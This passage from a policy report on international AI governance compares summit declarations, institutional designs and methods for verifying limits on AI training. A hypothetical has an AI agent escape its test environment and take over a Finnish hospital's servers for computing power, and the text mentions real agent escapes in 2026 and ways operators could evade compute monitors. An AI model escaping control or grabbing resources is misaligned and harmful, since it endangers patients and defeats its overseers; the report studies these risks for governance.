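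African diplomacy on AI has concentrated on development. The African Union's 2024 strategy is mainly about using AI for growth and public services, and governments meeting in Kigali in April 2025 proposed a $60 billion fund for AI on the continent. The published list of the Delhi declaration's supporters includes twelve African countries, but not the African Union or two of the continent's largest economies, Nigeria and South Africa.

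Kenya provides the clearest evidence of African influence on AI safety. It is the only African member of the institute network, and it took part in the joint tests that exposed weak safeguards in Kiswahili. Criminals who speak the language could exploit this weakness against anyone.

### Can a non-aligned host keep rivals in one room?

The record of the main AI declarations gives this claim only partial support:

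| Declaration | Host | Signatories | United States | China | Severe risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | UK | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Warns of catastrophic harm |
| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | South Korea and UK | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Plans shared thresholds |
| Paris summit, February 2025 | France | 61 | No | Yes | Very little |
| Delhi, February 2026 | India | 91 | Yes | Yes | None |
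| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | France | Nine governments, plus companies | No | No | Covers tests, shutdown and incidents |

India deserves some credit for getting both the United States and China to sign the Delhi summit's declaration after the United States had refused to sign the one in Paris. But a non-aligned host is not essential. The UK, a close American ally, got both countries to sign a much stronger text at Bletchley, and Washington and Beijing arranged their own AI dialogue in 2026 without a third country bringing them together.

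Since the Bletchley summit, the United States, China or both have not signed the texts with the most substance on severe risks. This partly supports the charge that hosts remove safety content to secure attendance. But the number of countries does not seem to be the main problem, because the governments at Bletchley, including both powers, agreed on a warning about catastrophe when the United States still wanted one. By February 2026 the Trump administration did not want such a warning, and a host that insisted on it would probably have lost the American signature.

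India still gave up more than it needed to. The United States accepted the word "secure" and says openly that it worries about cyberattacks and biological weapons. India could have kept all the development projects and also proposed a sentence asking developers to test for both risks. That would have been worth trying even if India had to drop the sentence on the last night.

A broad meeting can be useful without a strong declaration, because officials from rival governments can talk informally and smaller countries can learn whom to call in an emergency. But these benefits are hard to measure, and after five days of meetings a host should have something more definite to show, such as a list of contacts or an agreed form for reporting incidents.

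### The next summit, in Geneva

Switzerland will host the next AI summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Environment minister Albert Rösti announced the dates at the UN's first AI dialogue, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). Switzerland is militarily neutral but closer to Europe than India is, and it has signed the Council of Europe's AI convention.

The government has chosen the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and set two priorities: using AI for innovation and social progress, and developing it reliably and responsibly. La Télé's *Sommet sur l'IA 2027 à Genève* (2026) puts the planned cost at nearly six million francs and reports that sponsors are to have no influence. Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, will be in charge of carrying out the summit's aims. At CERN, which is famous for getting scientists from rival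 countries to work together, she saw both the value of such cooperation and how it can break down, as the laboratory ended most of its cooperation with Russia while she was there.

The Swiss plans so far allow for discussion of severe risks but do not promise it. Rösti wants developing countries to take part and hopes to connect technical standards, science and practical uses. The threats he named in his July speech on behalf of about 40 countries were arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions.

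Since the Delhi summit, the United States and China have agreed in principle to warn each other about AI incidents. This gives Switzerland an opportunity that India did not have, because Swiss diplomats could propose that every government at the Swiss summit support the same idea. They should start early. EU governments received a revised draft of the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) as late as 10 February, eleven days before India released the final text, which left little time to negotiate anything that Washington or Beijing might dislike.

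## Which institutions could sustain or deepen the cooperation?

Governments could build an incident channel with agreed thresholds faster than any other institution, and it would fill the most dangerous gap in the present arrangements. Scientific panels and unofficial dialogues can help governments keep talking and work from the same evidence, but they cannot restrain a developer. An inspection agency could do so, but it would need the consent of the United States and China, and most of the tools for checking compliance with a limit on AI training are still experimental.

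### Six designs and their precedents

People who design AI institutions usually borrow from older ones. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the literature, found proposals modelled on aviation, climate science, particle physics, finance and nuclear control. Governments set up most of these bodies within a few years, but the strongest powers often came much later:

| Design | Precedent | How long the precedent took | Does it need the US and China? |
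|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Two years from founding (1988) to first report, and two more to a climate treaty | No, but its findings carry less weight without them |
| Inspection agency | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Under four years from proposal (1953) to opening (1957), and 40 more to its widest inspection powers (1997) | Yes |
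| Standards club | International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO); Financial Action Task Force (FATF) | ICAO: over two years from treaty (1944) to opening (1947). FATF: nine months to its first standards (1990), and ten more years to its first blacklist | Not at first, but it needs a market that developers cannot ignore |
| Joint laboratory | CERN | Five years from proposal (1949) to founding (1954), and three more to its first accelerator | No |
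| Track-two dialogue | Pugwash conferences | Six years from first meeting (1957) to the test ban they helped prepare (1963) | It needs their experts, not their governments |
| Incident channel with thresholds | Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident | Six months from the Chernobyl disaster to entry into force (1986) | Only for incidents that involve them |

### A scientific panel

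The IPCC summarises published research and does none of its own. Scientists write the reports, and government delegates approve each report's short summary line by line. This makes the summary slow to produce and cautious, but a minister can't easily disown a sentence that their own delegate approved.

AI already has the UN panel and the *International AI Safety Report*, whose writers can publish without governments' approval. Speed is probably worth more than official approval for a technology that changes every month, even though the lack of approval made it easier for the United States to walk away from the 2026 report.

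A scientific panel on AI would have less access to evidence than the IPCC does. Anyone can measure carbon dioxide in the air, but much of the evidence about frontier AI is in companies' unreleased models and internal records. A panel with no right to see that evidence will often describe outdated systems. Governments could partly solve this by asking developers to give the panel confidential incident records. Even then, good science might not lead to action. Global emissions kept rising for decades after the IPCC's first report.

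### An inspection agency

The IAEA checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Each country declares its material, and inspectors compare the declaration with what they find, leaving seals and cameras in place between visits. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), the agency's early safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and it now has 178 member states. Its inspectors missed Iraq's secret weapons programme before 1991 because they mostly visited sites that Iraq had declared. In response, the agency gained wider powers in 1997.

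The same paper lists three common objections to an IAEA for AI: governments disagree about the risks, AI is intangible software, and the IAEA has failed. The software objection is weaker than it sounds because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can count. But counting chips doesn't show whether they are running a hospital's booking system or training a dangerous model. A thief can also copy a finished model, which is impossible with enriched uranium.

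The politics of AI and nuclear weapons differ even more. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty let them keep theirs. An AI agency would have to start by inspecting the two leading countries, the United States and China. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* argues that China cannot accept outside access to model weights and training processes, and that the United States has no incentive to constrain its industry by treaty when it can regulate at home.

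*We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026) argues that willing states should found an international AI agency without waiting for either power. The agency would maintain a global evidence base, support common standards for testing and incident reports, and help governments train regulators, but it would not license every model. It would be useful, but mainly as a service to its members, because it would have few frontier laboratories to inspect.

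*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a more ambitious proposal by Robinson, under which the United States and China would negotiate an initial agency by 2028. The IAEA's history suggests that they could open an office by then if they wanted one, but appointing inspectors with real powers would take much longer.

### A standards club

Members of a standards club agree on minimum rules and restrict business with countries that do not meet them. Governments set aviation standards through the International Civil Aviation Organization, and each can turn away airlines from countries with poor oversight. Since 1992 American officials have rated foreign aviation regulators, and airlines from a country whose regulator fails cannot open new routes to the United States. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 created to fight money laundering, has no treaty. It publishes lists of countries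 with weak controls, which makes banks elsewhere wary of dealing with those countries.

Countries could form an AI club and admit to their markets only models from countries whose regulators enforce agreed tests. Chinese and Western scientists who met in Venice in 2024 similarly suggested making market access conditional on compliance with global standards, according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. The club would not need every country, but its market would have to be too valuable for developers to lose. The American market gave the aviation and banking rules much of their force. Without the American market, the EU would have to supply most of the pressure and would risk American retaliation.

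AI is harder to control at borders than aviation or banking. An airliner has to land in another country and a bank needs to deal with foreign banks, but anyone can download an open-weight model. A club could therefore influence which AI systems hospitals, banks and ministries buy, but have little effect on which ones criminals use. Members would also need a test to enforce, and the institute network has not yet agreed on one for severe risks. Still, a club is the most promising long-term design for binding rules, because it can begin with a few members and make joining attractive to others.

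### A joint laboratory

Centre for Future Generations' *AI preparedness* recommends a "CERN for AI", a jointly governed institution with enough computing power to train advanced models and do safety research. Twelve European countries founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, to pool their money for machines that none of them could easily afford alone. The United States and China were not among the founders, and they would not have to join the AI institution either.

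CERN's scientists can publish almost everything because discovering a new particle doesn't give anyone a product or a weapon. An international frontier AI laboratory would have to keep its model weights secret, and its members would argue about whose companies and armies could use them. Its equipment would also become outdated faster, because AI chips fall behind in a few years, whereas CERN still uses an accelerator from 1959.

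A smaller laboratory that built only tests and verification tools would avoid most of these disputes. It would also cost far less, and Chinese and American scientists could more plausibly work there together.

### Track-two dialogues

Track-two dialogues are unofficial talks between experts from different countries, often held with their governments' knowledge. The best known in this field are the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which met in Oxford in 2023, Beijing and Venice in 2024, and Shanghai in July 2025 (IDAIS, *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*). The signatories of the Beijing and Venice statements include Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, who have both won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour (*International Dialogues on AI Safety*).

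In Beijing the scientists proposed red lines against AI that copies or improves itself autonomously, seeks power or deceives its creators. In Venice they proposed that frontier developers should have to show their own governments that their systems would not cross such lines. Digital Watch reports that AI Safety Connect, which held talks alongside the Delhi summit, also meets during the UN General Assembly.

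The Pugwash conferences of the Cold War had an advantage that these groups lack, because some of their scientists had helped build nuclear weapons and several advised their governments. Today many of the people who know most about frontier models work for companies and cannot discuss their employers' secrets with competitors. It is also hard to trace any government decision on AI directly to an IDAIS statement.

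These talks cost little, however, and can continue when official ones stop. They are most useful when the participants do technical work that governments will need later, rather than issue another statement of concern. In November 2026, for example, twelve Chinese and Western researchers published a joint study of how their countries could check each other's AI commitments (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026, in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*).

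### Incident channels with agreed thresholds

When the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days, and admitted the accident only after instruments at a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. The convention that followed requires members to notify any other country an accident might affect, directly or through the IAEA.

Governments could require a warning whenever an AI agent has entered another organisation's computers without permission and its operator has not stopped it within an hour. The trigger has to be specific enough for a tired engineer to recognise in the middle of the night, and "serious incident" would be too vague. Any two states could begin with this trigger, and others could be added later.

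An AI agent can be harder to identify than radiation. Sweden could measure the fallout from Chernobyl with its own instruments, but a hospital whose computers have failed may not know that the intruder is an AI agent, let alone whose it is. The duty to give warning therefore has to start with the company running the agent.

### A hospital in another country

Suppose that on a Saturday in December 2026 a company in California is testing an unreleased AI agent. The agent gets out of its test environment and takes over servers at a Finnish hospital network to obtain more computing power. Patient records freeze, and doctors postpone operations. Several rules already apply:

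| Who tells whom | Under what duty | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital tells Finland's cyber authorities | The EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive: an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 | The hospital can report an intrusion, but may not know that AI is involved |
| Finland tells other affected EU countries | The same directive | The warning does not have to reach the United States |
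| Finnish police contact American police | The Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which has contact points open day and night | The system is for criminal investigations, and tracing the agent may take days |
| The company tells the EU's AI Office | The AI Act; under its code of practice, within two days of learning that its model seriously disrupted critical infrastructure | The company may argue that an unreleased model is exempt as research |
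| The company tells California | State law: within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | Loss of control generally counts only if it has killed or injured someone |
| The US government tells Finland | None | The company may not have told the US government |

The reporting process has a gap between the company and Finland. By Sunday, Finland knows that a hospital has been attacked but not what attacked it. The company may know that its agent has escaped without knowing where it went. Even if it works out which network the agent entered, it has no direct duty to warn Finland. If it reports to the AI Office, the officials who receive that report are not the ones handling the hospital's, and someone has to notice that both reports describe the same event.

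A quick rescue would depend on goodwill. Finland has signed the Paris Declaration, and the company may have too, but the signatories promised only to explore a joint warning mechanism. An engineer at the company might phone the Finnish authorities if no lawyer objected and someone had the right number.

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* describes a similar incident in May 2017 that did not involve AI, when the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It affected over a third of the trusts that run hospitals and other services in England's National Health Service. Some shut down their systems because central advice had not reached them early enough. An independent researcher with the right technical detail was more useful than any diplomatic channel, stopping the spread that evening by registering an internet domain. The attack still cost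 the health service £92 million.

An accidental attack from American servers would be more dangerous if it hit a hospital in China. Chinese rules require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents within an hour, so the Chinese government might learn of the attack long before the US government learned that it was an accident. The US-China incident channel exists for this situation, but neither government has said who would answer. The two countries' armed forces may eventually get their own channel under a memorandum that the governments have agreed to sign (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*).

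A Kenyan hospital would have even less help from abroad. Kenya belongs to the institute network, but the network has no emergency role. If a criminal were running a downloaded open-weight model, no developer would be monitoring how it was used.

Governments could repair much of this without creating new institutions. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) argued that strengthening the existing, weak international institutions is the most realistic path for AI governance, and the hospital case supports their view. Many countries already have a national cyber response team. Governments could require frontier developers to tell the team in the affected country as soon as they know that an agent has escaped, and let the teams forward technical details without waiting for diplomats.

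### How could anyone verify a limit?

Early warnings require little trust, but limits on AI development require either a lot of trust or a way to check compliance. In early 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, the Americans wanted seven on-site inspections a year and the Soviets would accept only three (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). That summer they settled for a ban that left out underground tests and covered only tests in the air, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. An AI agreement would probably also cover only what the two sides can check.

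*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report published by the University of Oxford, is fairly optimistic. Even on pessimistic assumptions, it found that governments could verify many agreements without speculative advances in technology. They could probably check rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. The available methods have different weaknesses:

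| Method | What it can detect | What it misses | Readiness in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | Declared chips that disappear or move | Chips smuggled or hidden before the count; what any chip is doing | Could begin now from sales records, with gaps |
| Data centre inspection | Extra chips, unusual wiring or power use at a declared site | Secret sites; training disguised as ordinary work | Visits are possible now, but the best sensors are experimental |
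| Hardware that reports its use | The amount and perhaps the type of computing | Older chips without the feature; successful tampering | Probably years from wide use |
| Partial re-running of training | False records of declared training | Training that nobody declared | Prototypes and research |
| Audited computing accounts | Computing that a company moves from customers to research | Mislabelled or unrecorded work | Could begin with willing companies, but not yet robust against cheating |
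| Whistleblower protection | Secret projects and falsified records | Projects known to very few people, or in places where staff dare not speak | Governments could legislate now |

An inventory counts chips because searching for hidden data centres is a poor strategy, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). But chips are small enough to smuggle. *Tracking AI Chips*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes large-scale smuggling around American export controls and examines location checks as a remedy. In one version, a trusted server sends a chip a coded message and times the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a reply within a thousandth of a second means that the chip is less than 150 kilometres away. The check does not show what the chip is computing.

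Inspectors could learn more by measuring a data centre's electricity. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) put a sensor around the power supply of a GPU, the kind of chip that does most AI training, and recorded 23.4 hours of its current. Kimpson built a detector using only recordings of permitted activity (an idle chip or one running a finished model), so that it would flag anything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows containing forbidden training, even when Kimpson tried five ways of disguising the work. It also caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with permitted work, usually within about three seconds.

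These results are impressive, but a data centre is much larger than Kimpson's experiment. The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, separate detectors on 1,000 chips would raise more than 100 false alarms an hour, although a single alarm is too little evidence for a reliable rate. A worse problem is that the operator could secretly train a model while inspectors record what permitted work looks like. The detector can then miss later hidden training without any sign of a fault, so inspectors would have to control the recording themselves.

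Chips with built-in monitoring would give inspectors more continuous information. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, combines such chips with cameras, sensors and inspectors at declared sites. It would also let an international council switch off chips remotely if the council could not confirm compliance. China is unlikely to accept that feature on American-designed chips. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that there were any. The United States and China would both have to help design the hardware and be free to take samples apart.

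So that inspectors could check its declared training, a developer would keep its code, data and regular saved copies of the model. Inspectors would choose random segments of the training, run them again and compare the results. If a fraction f of the segments is false and inspectors re-run n of them, the chance of finding at least one false segment is 1 − (1 − f)^n. Sixty checks give about a 95% chance if 5% of the segments are false, but only 45% if 1% are false. The inspectors would also need somewhere secure to work, since they would be handling the developer's most valuable secrets.

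A simpler rule would ban training at monitored sites and allow only inference, which means running finished models. Inspectors would re-run samples of a model's answers to confirm that the chips were running an approved model. This could also enforce a limit on deployment. In *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) warns against putting most technical and political effort into this approach. Lui thinks checking permitted training is arguably harder but would let some training continue. The warning is sensible because governments may refuse a ban that stops useful training as well as dangerous training.

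Cryptography may eventually allow verification without exposing secrets. Dong, writing for Tsinghua University's security centre, points out in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that modern methods can prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing the model's weights or data. Dong also wants records that expose tampering and show which model ran, what tools it used and what it did. Because Dong is a Chinese security expert, the proposal suggests that verification is not only an American demand.

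Companies could start by regularly reporting how they use their computing power and letting outside auditors check the reports, as Lifland (2026) proposes in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*. His main reason is that a company can evade almost any limit by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how a company would log the chip-hours and purpose of every job. In their illustration, a company that is slowing down cuts research on new capabilities from 66% of its computing to 20%.

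Dean and Larsen admit that their basic method could not withstand determined cheating, but they think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total computing, a company allowed to use 20% for research could secretly use 26%. That might be tolerable between American companies under one regulator, but China and the United States would probably want a smaller margin of error.

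Whistleblowers can reveal what instruments miss, such as a second set of records. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists whistleblower protection alongside software and hardware checks, and warns that companies' own reports cannot replace outside oversight. Under an international agreement, an engineer who told foreign inspectors about a secret project could face prosecution for espionage, so each government would need to make such reports legal in advance. Some governments would promise this and punish the person anyway, so inspectors would also need a way to protect identities.

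Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* recommends combining technical checks with intelligence, whistleblowers and audits. Anyone cheating would then have to evade several unrelated methods at once. A trusted, neutral third party could carry out some of this verification. The Centre for Future Generations suggests Europe for this role, and the Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* suggests Australia. Beijing might consider either too close to Washington, so a joint team that included Chinese specialists would be easier to defend.

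Research on verification is growing, and more than 100 researchers and engineers met in May 2026 to discuss re-running computations, sensors and cryptographic proofs, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that outsiders can already verify and audit constraints on frontier development. That is plausible for a company cooperating with its own regulator, but for rival states the more cautious view of David (in Somerville) (2026) in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a survey by a self-described non-expert, is closer to the truth. A pause agreed today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better verification tools would let the data centres switch back on, so the tools are also valuable to people who dislike pauses.

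Verifying international agreements on AI may become harder over time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that it may be very difficult to build checks that a violator could not defeat with the help of highly capable AI. Some verification methods also need years of development, so governments that want to be able to limit AI development in 2030 have to fund the research now.

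### When training needs less computing

Most of these methods measure chips and computing, so they have the same weakness as the EU's threshold. As researchers improve algorithms, training an equally capable model takes fewer calculations.

Suppose governments ban training runs above 10^26 operations, and the computing needed to reach any given level of ability halves every six months. After two years, a developer could match today's largest legal model with one-sixteenth of the computing, or about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the level at which the EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk. A developer that used the full 10^26 operations would get a model equivalent to one that takes 1.6 × 10^27 operations today. Models would have become much more capable without anyone breaking the limit.

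Better algorithms also make cheating easier. If they keep improving at the same rate, then two years from now the 6% of computing that auditors might overlook could do nearly as much as the company's whole stock of chips can do today. Because a small undeclared site becomes more useful every year, inspectors have to find ever smaller ones.

Governments could lower the computing limit regularly, but they would soon be inspecting universities and ordinary businesses. They could also limit the computing that companies use for research, as Dean and Larsen propose, which would slow the search for better algorithms as well as the training of new models. This seems better, though someone with a good idea and a few chips could still make progress. Tests of what models can do would catch gains that computing limits miss. But models can be tested only after at least some of their training, so governments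 need both tests and computing limits.

### Does fast progress require a crisis?

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a March 2026 paper by four Chatham House researchers, argues that rapid progress may become possible only when the consequences of doing nothing are too serious to ignore. The researchers think a disaster could weaken the vetoes that now block binding agreements, and that governments should prepare for that moment.

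Their historical examples partly support their argument. Besides the nuclear convention after Chernobyl, they cite the 2008 financial crisis, when governments created the Financial Stability Board within seven months after Lehman Brothers collapsed and later agreed tougher rules for banks. But the other two crises they study did little to strengthen international governance. WannaCry led to reforms in Britain but few elsewhere, because no international institution had jurisdiction or a plan. COVID-19 killed more than seven million people by official counts, yet the eventual Pandemic Agreement contains no binding commitments on matters as basic as sharing vaccines fairly.

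The researchers reasonably infer from this that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules if the cause is clear, all the major powers suffer equally, technical experts already have authority in the field, and institutions exist to coordinate the response. An AI crisis could easily fail to meet the first two conditions, which would make it more like COVID-19 than the 2008 financial crisis. If an American AI agent crippled Chinese hospitals, China would suffer, America would be blamed, and investigators might argue for months about whether anyone had ordered the attack.

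A crisis also isn't always necessary. Governments founded the IAEA, CERN and FATF without one. The Chatham House researchers illustrate the value of having a text ready with an amendment on refrigerant gases, which negotiators had drafted years before governments adopted it in Kigali in 2016. The same example shows that a ready text can succeed when politics shifts without a crisis.

The agent escapes in the summer of 2026 were a small test of the theory. Within months the United States and China agreed on a warning channel, and a group of states and companies issued the Paris Declaration, though it is hard to say how much the escapes contributed. Neither was binding on developers. Moderate alarm may therefore be enough for modest cooperation, while limits on frontier development probably need a bigger change in what American and Chinese leaders believe. That change could come from convincing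 test results as well as from a disaster.

Chesterman and Hall object that if governments wait for the first AI crisis before building serious institutions, they "will already have failed". They are right about the worst cases, since a government cannot count on a second chance after losing control of a very capable system. But they disagree with the Chatham House researchers less than the papers' titles suggest. Both want governments to build now, so the useful question is what to build first.

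*The Pre-Positioning Problem* draws on the political scientist John Kingdon's work to argue that opportunities for new policy are brief, and that the people who shape it already have a proposal and the contacts to get it heard. For AI, a short notification convention modelled on the nuclear notification convention should be among the first proposals to prepare. Its drafters could write the duty to warn now and let each government add optional chapters on inspections or training limits. This would fit the ready-made agreements that the Chatham House researchers recommend.

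They also want safety institutes to have a formal role in emergencies, with enough funding to carry it out, and teams of experts from allied countries ready to help one another. Governments should define beforehand what triggers emergency powers and which courts or legislatures can review their use. Otherwise, a frightened government might take powers and never give them back. Poorer countries also need help with their own emergency plans, because they had little say in the rules that affected them after the 2008 financial crisis.

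The cheapest way to prepare is to run an exercise. Officials from Finland, the United States, China and Kenya could spend a day working through the hospital case, using the telephone numbers and legal powers they really have. They would quickly learn which calls go unanswered.
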